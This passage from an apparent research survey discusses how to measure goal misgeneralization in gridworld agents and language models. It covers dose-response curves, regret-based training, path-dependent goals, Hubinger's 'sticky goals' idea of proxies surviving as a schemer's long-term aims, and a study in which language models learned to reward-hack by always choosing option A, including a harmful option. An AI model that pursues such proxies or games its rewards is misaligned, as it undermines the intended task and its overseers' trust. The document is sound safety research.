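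In the earlier example, the agent that always pursues the proxy lost at most 0.01 on average because only one training level in a hundred was distinguishing. An ideal adversary would give it only distinguishing levels, and it would lose nearly 1. That loss is above ε = 0.02, so the agent would fail however small α was in the original mixture.

This guarantee assumes that the adversary has access to distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct in them. The further the adversary falls short of the maximum regret, the weaker the guarantee. It also weakens when the agent sees only part of the level, because then even the best policy may have some regret.

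Real methods only approximate the ideal. Robust prioritized level replay, the simpler of the two methods Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested, stores 4,096 levels in a buffer. It draws new levels from the ordinary mixture, estimates the agent's regret on them, and keeps those with the highest regret for training. It examines about 3.1 million new levels over a run of 200 million training steps. At α = 0.01, about 31,000 of them are distinguishing, several times more than the buffer can hold. At α = 0.00001, only about 31 are, so the adversary has few distinguishing levels to select.

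The other method, ACCEL, also makes random edits to levels in the buffer, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse. In the main experiments, the edits never moved the cheese, so they could produce new distinguishing levels only from existing ones.

Both methods usually trained on a higher proportion of distinguishing levels than the mixture contained. In Cheese in the Corner, every version prevented misgeneralization at a nominal α of 0.01, where ordinary training failed. ACCEL was robust in all three games at every α above zero, down to 0.00001, when Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave it an exact calculation of the best possible return in each level. That calculation requires a program that can solve the game, which researchers wouldn't have for a harder task.

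Without such a program, the adversary has to estimate the best possible return. The usual estimate here was the highest return the agent had ever achieved in the level, which was far too low in Keys and Chests. Suppose the best possible return in a level with three chests is 2.9, but the agent usually opens one chest there and has never opened more. The estimated regret is about 0, but the true regret is about 1.9. If the agent once earned 2.9 in an ordinary level and now averages 2.4, the estimated regret there is 0.5, so the adversary prefers that level to the one with three chests.

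Chests are scarce in this game's distinguishing levels, so agents rarely do well there by chance. With this estimate, the adversary failed to favour distinguishing levels, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. Editing levels seems to have made ACCEL's results worse, since it could produce more of the levels whose regret was wrongly estimated.

Choosing the levels with the lowest return, rather than the highest regret, also fails. In Cheese in the Corner, for most values of α, an adversary that did this filled around 80 per cent of its buffer with levels where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. The agents didn't become competent even in ordinary levels, so a count of their goals would be meaningless.

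Two experiments with the same nominal α can therefore give the agent very different amounts of evidence against the proxy. Anyone who measures a frequency with a method that selects levels should report what share of the levels the agent actually trained on were distinguishing, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did.

### Fitting a dose-response curve

A single threshold hides how quickly the frequency falls. Pharmacologists describe the effect of different doses of a drug with a dose-response curve, and the same kind of curve would suit these experiments. If p(α) is the share of runs whose agent learns the proxy, a simple version is

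p(α) = p₀ / (1 + (α/α₅₀)^b).

Here p₀ is the frequency when α is zero, α₅₀ is the value of α at which the frequency has fallen to half of p₀, and b measures how steeply it falls.

None of the published sweeps has enough runs at the right values of α to estimate p₀, α₅₀ and b. Suppose p₀ is 1 and α₅₀ is 0.03. If b is 2, agents learn the proxy in 90 per cent of runs at α = 0.01 and in 8 per cent at α = 0.1. If b is 4, the figures are 99 per cent and 1 per cent. Suppose a researcher trains eight agents at each value of α and finds the proxy in all eight at 0.01 and in none at 0.1. The probability of this result is about 22 per cent if b is 2 and 85 per cent if b is 4, so it barely distinguishes between them. It also leaves α₅₀ uncertain, because any value well inside the range from 0.01 to 0.1 would fit.

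A better design would use a few pilot runs to find roughly the values of α at which agents change, then do most of the runs there. Twenty runs at each of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.1, plus twenty at zero, would take about 80 GPU hours in the corner game. The runs at zero are needed because p₀ can be well below 1, and estimating it from a curve fitted only to positive values of α would require extrapolation.

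The researcher can fit the curve by maximum likelihood, choosing the p₀, α₅₀ and b that make the observed counts most probable. Resampling whole runs at each α, as in the Multi-Bootstrap, then gives confidence intervals for all three, though it understates the uncertainty at any α where all twenty runs agree. If many agents fetch the cheese from some squares and not others, a yes-or-no classification discards too much information, and the researcher can instead fit each agent's episode-level rate and let α₅₀ differ between seeds.

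A paper should report how many distinguishing levels the agent saw as well as their share, because longer training raises the number without changing α. It should also report how far the cheese was from the corner, given what happened in the maze sweep. A simpler game would help here. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) uses a version of Cheese in the Corner on an 11 by 11 grid with no inner walls. The mouse can always reach the cheese, and a cheese placed uniformly at random lands in the corner only about once in 121 levels, so the nominal α is almost exactly the true one.

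### When the proxy never fails

The frequency at α = 0 measures something different from the rest of the curve. When α is above zero, an agent that pursues the intended goal gets more reward in training than one that pursues the proxy, and a perfect training algorithm would eventually find the difference. When α is zero, an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses no reward, so longer training or better optimization doesn't select against the proxy. Replaying levels with high regret doesn't help either, because none of the levels is distinguishing. ACCEL did prevent misgeneralization at a nominal α of zero when Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed its edits to move the cheese, but those edits added distinguishing levels to the training data.

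The goal an agent learns at α = 0 therefore depends on inductive bias, and also on the random seed when the bias allows more than one goal. Langosco and colleagues conclude that goal misgeneralization is unavoidable in this case if the algorithm's biases don't match the intended behaviour.

In the dish game, the design of the input can directly set that bias. With one grid for the cheese and one for the dish, the two grids are identical in every ordinary level, and the network's initial weights don't favour either. By symmetry, agents should prefer the dish in half of all runs, which would be a useful check on the counting method. With six dish grids, all seven object grids are identical in ordinary levels, so each update changes the first-layer weights for all seven by the same amount. When the objects later separate, the dish activates six sets of these changes and the cheese only one.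 Every policy earns the same reward in both versions, so any rise in the frequency above one half would come entirely from how the designers encoded the maze.

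## Varying training length, training order and model size

Two experiments with the same α can give different frequencies if their agents train for different lengths of time, had different earlier training, or differ in network size. All three variables also affect how competent an agent is, so a researcher who changes one has to check whether the agents now pursue a different goal or the same goal more skilfully.

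### Training length

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested longer training in Cheese on a Dish, the game in which ordinary training was most robust. They extended ordinary training from 200 million steps to 1,500 million, and the regret-based methods to 500 million. They tested each agent in 256 distinguishing levels every 100 million steps and averaged the results over three seeds. At α = 0.001, ordinary training gradually stopped producing misgeneralization after 200 million steps. The smaller α was, the less extra training helped. At values below 0.001, ordinary training did worse even after 1,500 million steps than most of the regret-based methods had done within 200 million.

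Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that this fits Theorem 1, since longer training should bring the agent closer to the best possible return and so lower ε. The number of distinguishing levels the agent sees may also explain much of the result. By the earlier estimate, an agent at α = 0.001 sees about 1,600 distinguishing levels in 200 million steps and would see about 11,700 in 1,500 million. That is close to the 15,600 that were enough for robustness at α = 0.01 in 200 million steps. At α = 0.0001, an agent would see only about 1,200 in 1,500 million steps.

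The agents at the smaller shares may therefore simply have seen too few distinguishing levels. Testing this would require training at α = 0.0001 for about 15 billion steps, or 50 GPU hours per run. If agents still went for the dish after that, the rarity of the distinguishing levels would matter as well as their number.

Researchers can study many training lengths in one run by saving copies of the agent, called checkpoints, and testing them all on the same levels. This works best with a constant learning rate, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues used, because the checkpoint at 200 million steps is then equivalent to an agent from a 200-million-step run. If the learning rate falls towards the end of training, as in many training recipes, a checkpoint from halfway through isn't equivalent to the end of a shorter run. Checkpoints from the same run also aren't independent, so fifteen checkpoints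 from each of three runs are still evidence about only three runs.

A score can rise between checkpoints because the agent has become more skilful or because its goal has changed. For example, an early checkpoint might reach the cheese in 30 per cent of distinguishing levels, the dish in 50 per cent and neither in 20 per cent. It then picks the cheese in 37.5 per cent of the levels where it reaches either one. If a later checkpoint reaches the cheese in 36 per cent of levels, the dish in 60 and neither in 4, that share is the same and the agent has become more skilful. If the later figures are 60, 20 and 20, the share rises to 75 per cent, so the agent's goal has changed. Further training of the more skilful agent might only make it better at finding dishes. It therefore makes sense to compare checkpoints that do equally well in ordinary levels, and to report the proxy score beside the true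 one.

An agent can also learn a proxy goal before it learns the intended one. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* describes an agent trained in the version of Cheese in the Corner without inner walls. The cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere in the room in the rest, so α was about two thirds. The agent first moved up and left with equal probability. It then learned to head reliably for the top left region, passing through the cheese on the way if it could. It learned to go straight to the cheese only later. A researcher who stopped training in the middle phase would have counted a proxy, even though the proxy failed in most training levels.

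The paper explains such stages as a trade-off between regret and complexity. It extends a theory of Bayesian learning, in which an idealized learner weighs all possible settings of the network against the data. Leaving out smaller terms, the learner after n episodes favours the kind of policy with the lowest value of

nG + λ log n,

where G is the policy's average regret and λ, the local learning coefficient, measures its complexity. The first term grows faster, so a simple policy with high regret can win early and lose later. If the proxy policy has regret G₁ and complexity λ₁, and the intended one has lower regret G₂ and higher complexity λ₂, the switch comes when

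n / log n = (λ₂ − λ₁) / (G₁ − G₂).

G₁ − G₂ equals α when an agent that pursues the proxy loses the whole reward in each distinguishing level and the intended policy loses nothing. With a complexity gap of 10, the switch happens after about 9,100 episodes at α = 0.01 and about 117,000 at α = 0.001. At α = 0, the switch never happens and the learner keeps whichever policy is simpler. These numbers only illustrate the formula, because real training adjusts a single network step by step. But the formula gives reason to expect α and training length to interact, so a frequency measured at one length may not hold at another.

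Experiments on image classifiers suggest that networks also learn a proxy earlier when it is more reliable. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports tests on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background usually matches the type of bird. The more closely a shortcut correlated with the correct label, the more easily the network learned it. One shortcut that the network learned faster than the correct label also ended up more influential. These results are only an analogy for what a maze agent learns, because a classifier doesn't act in an environment.

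### Training order

Brown and Young studied agents that learn one goal and then train on another, using the mazes and preference scores described earlier. Agents received a reward of 1 for reaching the target and −0.1 for every other step, with a limit of 200 steps. Brown and Young trained one agent on each of 12 coloured shapes for 3 million steps, then trained eight copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, each on a different red or black target. They left out blue targets in the second stage because blue, like red, occupies one colour channel and would largely have repeated the red results. This gave 108 agents, 12 one-stage and 96 two-stage. Another 190 agents trained in mazes that also contained a distractor, an object that earned no reward, which brought the total to 298.

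The agents kept much of what they had learned in the first stage. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, and had also come to prefer crosses. In two-stage agents without distractors, a feature that appeared only in the first target scored much higher on average than it did in comparable agents that had never trained on it.

When the two targets shared a feature, the agents learned less about the second target's new feature. An agent trained on a red object of another shape and then on a red cross valued crosses much less, and red more, than an agent trained only on the red cross. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". An animal that already expects food when it hears a tone learns little about a light that comes on with the tone. The red-seeking agent could already earn most of its reward by going to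 red things, so learning about the cross would have added little reward.

Reversing the order of two targets therefore mattered when they shared a feature, but had no strong effect when they didn't. These reversed pairs are the best way to study order, because both agents in a pair train for 6 million steps on the same two targets. Comparing a two-stage agent with a one-stage agent mixes the effect of order with the effect of training length.

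Brown and Young built a model, which they call latent policy gradients, to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with a list w of ten numbers, the same as the number of colours and shapes in the tests. Let φ list an object's features, with a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for the others. The value of the object to the agent is

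v = φ · Sw,

where S is a table of numbers that determines how quickly the agent learns to value each feature and how far learning about one feature affects another. In a maze with only the target, the predicted probability of reaching it is

p = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ).

Training on the target changes w in proportion to

(1 − τv) p(1 − p) Sᵀφ,

where Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns swapped, and τ controls how far the value can rise. The change points in the same direction throughout a stage and shrinks to zero when v reaches 1/τ. If w₀ is the list at the start of the stage, training to that point gives

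w = w₀ + [(1/τ − φ · Sw₀) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ.

The lists that give the target a value of 1/τ form a flat surface, and training moves w straight to the nearest point on it. A second stage moves w from there to the nearest point on another surface. Brown and Young fitted a τ of about 0.70, so the final value is about 1.43 and the probability of reaching the target is about 81 per cent.

A simplified case shows how this produces both persistence and blocking. Every feature is equally easy to learn, all values start at zero, and training on a target brings its total value to 1.4. Training on a red diamond raises red and diamond to 0.7 each. A red cross is then worth 0.7, so training on it adds another 0.7, split equally between red and cross. Red ends at 1.05 and cross at 0.35, half of what cross would have reached without the earlier training. Diamond stays at 0.7. In the reverse order, cross ends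 at 0.7 and diamond at 0.35. If the first target is a blue diamond instead, the two targets have no features in common, and all four features end at 0.7 in either order.

The features weren't equally easy to learn. On the fitted model's scale of how strongly a feature drives generalization, a cross scores 8.9, red 4.5, a diamond 3.5 and black 1.6. This fits the behaviour of two one-stage agents. The one trained on a red cross mainly sought crosses, while the one trained on a red diamond mainly sought red things. Black probably scores low because the maze walls are also black.

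It is not very surprising that old goals persist when the second stage contains only the new target. The maze has no blue diamonds, so an agent loses no reward by still valuing them, and the old goal is in the same position as a proxy at α = 0. In mazes with a distractor, the update has an extra term that lowers the value of the distractor's features, so the model predicts that the value of blue diamonds would fall if they kept appearing as distractors. The results without distractors show that training leaves an old goal in place when nothing penalizes it, but they don't show that the old goal resists correction.

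### How much the order matters

Brown and Young compared the model with simpler versions. They measured the average gap between the predicted and observed shares of episodes in which an agent reached one object, the other or neither. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction.

| Version | Error when fitted to all 298 agents | Error on two-stage agents when fitted to one-stage agents |
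|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Gives every outcome the same probability | 0.368 | 0.378 |
| Fits a separate score to each object for each agent | 0.092 | not applicable |

The full model uses 57 numbers shared by all the agents: 55 in S, plus τ and a common starting value. Fitting separate scores takes 7,152 numbers and predicts nothing from the training history, but it gives the lowest error that any model based on such scores could reach. The full model closes about 79 per cent of the gap between the error from assuming equal probabilities and that minimum. The version that ignores order closes 78 per cent, and the version that uses only the last stage closes 59 per cent.

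Brown and Young conclude that the values of these agents are path dependent, meaning that they depend on the course of training. Most of the evidence supports a weaker claim, that an agent's values depend on everything it has trained on, not just the latest target. The order of the stages adds little, as Brown and Young acknowledge. Order matters more in the last column, possibly because one-stage agents have no stage order. The order-blind version can't adjust its 57 numbers there to make up for leaving order out.

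Brown and Young used only one seed per training history, but they argue that the many permutations of colours and shapes serve a similar purpose to extra seeds. This seems fair for average effects such as persistence, but not for individual histories. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that roughly half the agents trained on the same red line went for its colour and half for its shape, so one agent's preference may be partly due to its seed. The 96 two-stage agents also descend from only 12 first-stage agents, so a quirk in one of those 12 could pass to all eight of its copies.

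### Sticky goals

In *Sticky goals*, Hubinger proposed a more demanding test of path dependence. He imagined a model that has learned some proxy goals and then learns enough about its training to score better by aiming directly at what training rewards. Training could replace the proxies with the rewarded goal. It could also turn the proxies into long-term goals, with the model pursuing the rewarded goal as a means to them, which would make it a schemer. A goal is sticky to the extent that training keeps and repurposes it. Hubinger thought it quite unclear which outcome training would favour.

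In his main example, an agent learns to build houses out of diamonds in one area of Minecraft. Training then alternates between two stages. In one, the agent earns reward for collecting diamonds but can't enter the building area. In the other, it earns no reward and can do as it likes. If it goes back to building houses, the original goal has survived training that rewarded only diamonds.

One commenter offered to bet 10 to 1 against stickiness, predicting that the agent would fail to build houses more than 90 per cent of the time. Another wanted separate evidence that something, such as a skill, can carry over between the two rounds of training. Otherwise, a failure to build houses might mean only that the new training had erased everything. A further objection was that such an agent might not reason well enough to treat diamonds as a means to houses, so the goal of building houses could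 not persist that way. Hubinger largely agreed with these objections but still thought the experiment worth running.

Brown and Young's results don't answer the question, because reaching a red cross is not a means to reaching a blue diamond. Keys and Chests would allow a closer test. After ordinary training on chests, a researcher could lock the chests for the first half of each episode and reward the agent for collecting keys, then unlock them for the second half and give no reward. Agents trained only on keys would show how many chests an agent opens by accident. To check that something carries over from the first training, the researcher could test whether agents trained on chests learn to collect keys faster than untrained agents do.

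Opening chests still wouldn't show that the agent wanted keys as a means, since it might value keys and open chests separately. A further test could offer more keys than chests. An agent that wanted keys only for opening chests would stop collecting them once it had enough. Training many agents and testing each one this way would give the share of runs in which the old goal survives in this form, which Hubinger's single-agent example can't provide.

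### Model size

Hubinger had earlier suggested varying a model's capacity to see whether it learns different proxies, and in *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* he also asks whether limiting capacity could produce approximate alignment. No published experiment seems to vary a network's width or depth in these games and count the learned goals. Langosco and colleagues based their agents on a single design, the IMPALA network without its memory component. Ramanauskas and Şimşek reused it, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a similar one.

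Comparing separate studies can't show how model size affects the agents' preferences, because the studies use different mazes and objects. It is also unclear which network is larger. The maze network that Mini and colleagues examined has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which process an image piece by piece. Brown and Young's network has 4.8 million parameters but only three convolutional layers, and about 98 per cent of its parameters are in a single later layer.

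The nearest reinforcement learning evidence is from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), which varied network size while training on a reward that differed from the intended one. Larger networks earned more of the training reward and less of the true reward, which sometimes dropped suddenly. But this is reward misspecification, where optimizing the training reward better can be expected to do more harm. In goal misgeneralization, better optimization should favour the intended goal when α is above zero and neither goal when α is zero. We therefore can't infer from this result whether larger networks would learn proxy goals more or less often.

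Research on supervised learning, in which a model trains on examples with known answers, suggests that large networks can rely more on proxies than small ones. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) cites earlier work in which over-parameterization, or having many more parameters than the data require, made spurious correlations worse. It did so when training gave extra weight to the rare examples that break the correlation, such as boats on green backgrounds when most boats in the data have blue ones. One possible reason is that a large network can memorize these examples without learning what a boat looks like. An agent trained repeatedly on a fixed set of levels could also memorize the distinguishing levels, but this would be harder in gridworlds that keep generating new ones.

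Width and depth may also have different effects. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2025) compared image classifiers trained on skewed and clean data to see how much each layer contributed to a shortcut. The shortcut was spread throughout the network. Shallow layers contributed mostly by encoding the misleading feature, and deep layers mostly by losing the useful one. This is a reason to vary depth separately from width, though it doesn't establish what adding layers would do. In the language task that Zhao and colleagues studied, six-layer models tended to follow one of two rules consistently, while three-layer models trained on the same data mixture followed neither. Size could therefore change how sharply runs divide between the rules, as well as how many learn the proxy.

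An experiment on model size also has to account for competence, since a small network may navigate badly and a large one may master the game in fewer steps. One solution is to compare networks at the first checkpoint where each reaches, say, 95 per cent of the best possible return in ordinary levels, and again after a fixed number of training steps. Each size may also need its own learning rate. The researcher should choose it using ordinary levels alone, because choosing the rate that does best in levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy would select for the intended goal.

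### One experiment for all three

In a factorial design, the researcher varies several factors at once and trains agents under every combination, so each run provides evidence about all of them. Cheese on a Dish would suit this design, because agents probably learn little from its distinguishing levels except which object matters. The researcher could use networks of half, standard and double width, and two values of α from the range where pilot runs give mixed results.

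An experiment could vary the order by spreading the distinguishing levels evenly through training, putting them all in the first half, or putting them all in the second half, with the same total each time. If early goals block later ones, as Brown and Young's results suggest, agents that see all their distinguishing levels late should pursue the dish more often. If agents instead forget what later training doesn't reinforce, the agents that see those levels early should pursue the dish more often.

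Three widths, three orders and two values of α make 18 combinations. With 16 seeds for each, the experiment needs 288 runs, or 96 for each width and each order. By the earlier rule of about 90 runs per condition, this would usually detect a difference between average proxy frequencies of 30 and 50 per cent. Comparing training lengths needs no extra runs if each run lasts 400 million steps and the researcher tests checkpoints along the way. The 96 runs with evenly spread levels give the clearest comparison of lengths, because α stays constant throughout each run.

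| Network | Runs | GPU time per run (A100) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half width | 96 | up to 80 minutes | up to 128 hours |
| Standard width | 96 | about 80 minutes | about 128 hours |
| Double width | 96 | up to about 320 minutes | up to about 512 hours |

These times are extrapolated from the 40 minutes that Abdel Sadek and colleagues report for 200 million steps. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the computation in most layers, though a GPU may do some of the extra work in parallel. The whole experiment would take at most about 770 GPU hours, less than the 1,200 they used for their main experiments.

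The design would be less reliable for detecting interactions, such as whether order matters more in wide networks. An interaction is a difference between two differences, and its standard error in a balanced design is twice that of a single difference. Detecting an interaction of 20 percentage points would therefore take about four times as many runs, or around 1,150 runs and 3,100 GPU hours.

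## Testing whether the frequencies hold in other environments and in language models

The frequencies so far come from a few small games. They matter beyond those games only if they help predict what training will do elsewhere. Researchers can test this by predicting a frequency for a new setting before training any agents there, then comparing the prediction with the frequency they observe.

### A ladder of predictions

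It makes sense to start with tests that change very little, and the easiest is to predict the results of new seeds. If 50 of 100 agents learned the proxy and only the seeds change, another 100 runs should produce between 36 and 64 such agents about 95 per cent of the time. A result outside that range suggests that something else changed, such as a software library.

The next test is whether the dose-response curve predicts the frequency at an unseen value of α. A researcher could fit the curve to runs at 0.01 and 0.1 and predict the frequency at 0.03. Predicting the frequency at α = 0 is riskier, because inductive bias then determines the outcome.

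The next test uses an unseen environment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found thresholds of about 10 per cent in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, but only about 1 per cent in Cheese on a Dish. Someone who had seen only the first two results would probably have predicted 10 per cent for the third.

A researcher could then keep the game and change the architecture, for instance by replacing the convolutional network with a transformer. The last and hardest test is on a pretrained language model, where the task, architecture, training data and starting weights all change at once. If a prediction failed there, nobody could tell which change was responsible, so the earlier tests are worth doing first. Brown and Young have done something similar within one maze, using one-stage agents to make predictions about two-stage agents.

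The Brier score is a simple way to score such predictions. If q is the predicted probability that a run learns the proxy, and o is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, the score is the average over runs of

(q − o)².

A lower score is better. Suppose a researcher predicts 70 per cent, and 16 of 20 new agents learn the proxy. Those 16 agents contribute 0.3² = 0.09 each and the other four contribute 0.7² = 0.49 each, so the score is 3.4 / 20 = 0.17. A forecast of 80 per cent would have scored 0.16, the best possible for a single forecast on these results, and a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25. The researcher therefore needs to compare the score with that of another forecast, such as the average frequency across all earlier environments.

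### Why more seeds don't help with a new environment

A hierarchical model can combine results from several environments. It treats each environment as having its own effect, drawn from a common distribution. If p is the probability that a run in environment j learns the proxy, the model could be

log(p / (1 − p)) = m + β₁ log α + β₂ log T + β₃ log N + uⱼ.

The left-hand side is the log-odds of learning the proxy, which is 0 when p is 50 per cent, about 1.39 at 80 per cent and about −1.39 at 20 per cent. T is the number of training steps and N the number of network parameters. The number m sets the overall level, the βs measure the effects of the three variables, and uⱼ is the effect of the environment, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Runs at α = 0 need a separate term, since the logarithm of zero is undefined.

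If every agent learns the proxy when α is tiny, this model has the same form as the dose-response curve, and uⱼ shifts the curve's halfway point, α₅₀. With a steepness of 2, a tenfold difference in α₅₀ changes the log-odds by 4.6, enough to lower the frequency from 50 per cent to 1 per cent. If the thresholds in the corner and dish games really differ by a factor of ten, the environment effect is very large.

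Suppose a researcher has measured three environments at the same α, training length and network size. There were so many runs that chance hardly matters, and the frequencies are 20, 50 and 80 per cent. The log-odds have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.39. The 95 per cent prediction range for a fourth environment is then

0 ± 4.30 × 1.39 × √(1 + 1/3) ≈ 0 ± 6.9,

or from 0.1 to 99.9 per cent. The multiplier is 4.30, rather than the usual 1.96, because three environments give a poor estimate of σ. Even if the researcher somehow knew that σ was 1.39, the range would still be about 4 to 96 per cent.

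More seeds would barely help. With σ fixed at 1.39, increasing the runs in each environment from 20 to 2,000 lowers the standard error of the predicted log-odds only from about 1.63 to about 1.60. Measuring more environments would help more. Twelve with the same spread would narrow the range to about 4 to 96 per cent without outside knowledge of σ, but that is still very wide.

To narrow the range further, the researcher has to explain why environments differ. One possible explanation is that the goal moves around in the ordinary levels of some games but not others, which might account for the gap between the corner and dish games. Alternatively, the researcher can train some agents in the new environment. If 10 of 20 learned the proxy, the 95 per cent interval would be 27 to 73 per cent, much narrower than the range from thousands of runs in other environments.

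The model also assumes that α has the same effect in every environment. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. The study trained models to follow rules in prompts where particular tokens tended to fill particular roles, then reversed those roles in the test. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, models generalized well if training had no such bias, but failed if the bias was complete. With a larger vocabulary, they generalized well at every level of bias. So a proxy that never failed in training prevented generalization only with the smaller vocabulary. If β₁ also varies between environments, predictions for a new one are even less certain.

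Finally, the calculation treats the new environment as another draw from the same distribution, which is reasonable for a fourth gridworld but hard to defend for a language model.

### Reasons to expect transfer

The training methods are closely related. Researchers trained most of the maze agents with PPO and some of the language models in the experiments below with GRPO, which samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Both methods use gradients to make rewarded behaviour more likely. The other language models learned by supervised fine-tuning, which uses gradients to make a model imitate example answers. Some results about gradient training don't depend on a particular game, either. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a two-layer network that must learn whether two inputs differ, when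 a simpler feature also predicts the answer. Using the simpler feature eventually suppresses the correct solution, and the paper proves that the simpler feature dominates when its correlation with the answer is as strong as possible.

Networks may also share preferences for certain features. Brown and Young's agents preferred shape, and they note that earlier work found the same preference in convolutional networks. A familiar feature also blocked their agents from learning a new one. They compare this to gradient starvation, where dominant features suppress the learning of others. They argue that a theory of how training shapes goals has to start in controlled settings, where researchers can vary the training systematically. But Langosco and colleagues found a preference for colour in a different maze, so the bias towards shape doesn't transfer reliably even between mazes.

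The best evidence that some regularities survive a change of model comes from language models. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models from four families on unsafe answers about one topic, such as medicine. They then measured how often each model gave unsafe advice on that topic and on others, such as do-it-yourself repairs. For each pair of topics, the two rates roughly followed

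Φ⁻¹(rate on the other topic) = a + k Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained topic).

Φ⁻¹ converts a share to a position on the standard normal curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. The values of a and k were roughly the same across models, and changing the learning rate or training length mostly moved a model along the line. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to four models and predicted the fifth, the median R-squared was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

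This resembles the test with a new architecture but is easier. The forecaster has to measure the new model's rate on the trained topic first, and each pair of topics needs its own line. One exception was OLMo-3-7B, whose slope k from extreme sports to medicine was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models. Training only three of a model's layers could also change the slope.

Tests that take little compute can sometimes predict more important behaviour. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave language models tasks that a shallow pattern could seem to solve. In one, the prompt contained three sums whose answers were 1, 2 and 3, followed by a sum whose answer was 8. A model that followed the pattern would say 4. Wen and colleagues used these tests to pick a promising checkpoint and a poor one from the same pretraining run. After identical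 training in mathematics, the promising checkpoint scored 36.3 per cent on a set of hard science questions and the poor one scored 29.8 per cent. After general fine-tuning, the promising checkpoint was also more robust when an attacker supplied the first words of a harmful answer. These results are encouraging, but the initial tests used the same language model as the later ones, and the main comparison involved only two checkpoints.

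### Reasons to doubt it

Ramanauskas and Şimşek question how far their findings apply beyond toy examples. They traced much of their agents' apparent preference for colour to an arbitrary choice of colour channel, and they note that real images rarely contain such pure colours. They also worry that their maze wasn't varied enough for agents to learn any meaningful generalization, and they expect more complex agents to have a real preference between colour and shape. If they are right, the frequency measured in the small maze partly reflects how the maze was drawn.

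Toy agents also start from random weights, while a language model has already learned concepts from text. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested a language-model agent in gridworlds. The agent always fetched a key when a locked door blocked its path. But objects that looked like goals and had no function also influenced it, possibly because it had already learned to associate keys with progress in games.

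What a model has learned before fine-tuning can also affect the results. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that models' internal activations on test prompts, recorded before any narrow fine-tuning, predicted how aligned the models' answers to those prompts would be afterwards. Frequencies measured in randomly initialized networks give no information about the effect of earlier learning.

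Another objection is that scheming, as Carlsmith describes it, requires a system to understand that it is in training. Maze agents have no model of the training process, so counting how often they learn proxy goals can't show how often that understanding would change what training produces.

A toy game also has far fewer candidate goals than a language model's training. An agent in the dish game has two obvious ones, and a researcher can measure how often it learns each. A language model's ordinary training data fit many possible goals, including some that nobody has thought of, so a frequency of one half in the dish game has no obvious counterpart there.

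Generalization can be unstable even during a single language model's training. On the task with answers that counted upwards, a checkpoint of OLMo3-32B at 2.17 trillion tokens answered 81 per cent of the test questions correctly. The score was 0 at 2.19 trillion tokens and 81.7 per cent at 2.21 trillion. Wen and colleagues also found that a checkpoint's results on one dataset usually correlated only weakly with its results on another, though the correlations were higher for larger models.

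The arguments for transfer mostly concern the direction of an effect, such as whether training selects a simpler proxy more often, while the objections mostly concern the size of the frequency. A gridworld experiment could therefore give the right direction but a badly wrong frequency, so a forecaster should predict both and score them separately.

### Language models trained on ambiguous rewards and data

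Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, ran an experiment very similar to CoinRun. They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and trained ten language models on 1,266 of them, with up to three seeds per model. In training, the correct answer was always option A. A model could earn reward by solving the problem or by choosing A, so α was zero. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the correct answers in random positions.

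Many models learned to choose A after the biased training. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose it 99 per cent of the time and got about 26 per cent of the questions right. After the same training with shuffled answers, it chose A 33 per cent of the time and got about 67 per cent right. Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94 per cent of the time after the biased training, but the larger Qwen models mostly kept solving the problems.

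Some models could still do the mathematics. In about 29 per cent of the test questions, the biased Qwen2.5-1.5B reached the correct number in its written reasoning and then selected a wrong option. This is a clear case of goal misgeneralization, because the model could still solve the problem but followed the proxy when choosing its answer. The bias also carried over to other subjects. When one question offered killing people for money as option A and honest work as option B, this model chose killing in 84 per cent of 50 samples, but it never chose killing when the options were swapped.

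Further training with shuffled answers only partly reversed this. After 200 more steps, the model still chose the harmful option A in 70 per cent of samples. In two of its training runs, it also chose A on about 84 per cent of general-knowledge questions.

Solving the problems earns the same reward as always choosing A only if the model solves every problem, though Mishra and colleagues describe the two rewards as identical. A model that gets 67 per cent right could raise its reward by half by always choosing A, so training favours the proxy. Stronger models have less to gain, which may be why the larger Qwen models were less prone to learn the proxy. This can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1-8B got 82 per cent right with shuffled answers and still learned to choose A. The first stage of training may also have helped the proxy, because it asked for a letter without any reasoning.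 The gridworld agents could reach the goal about as well as the proxy in ordinary levels, so their frequency at α = 0 measures something different from the language models' frequency.

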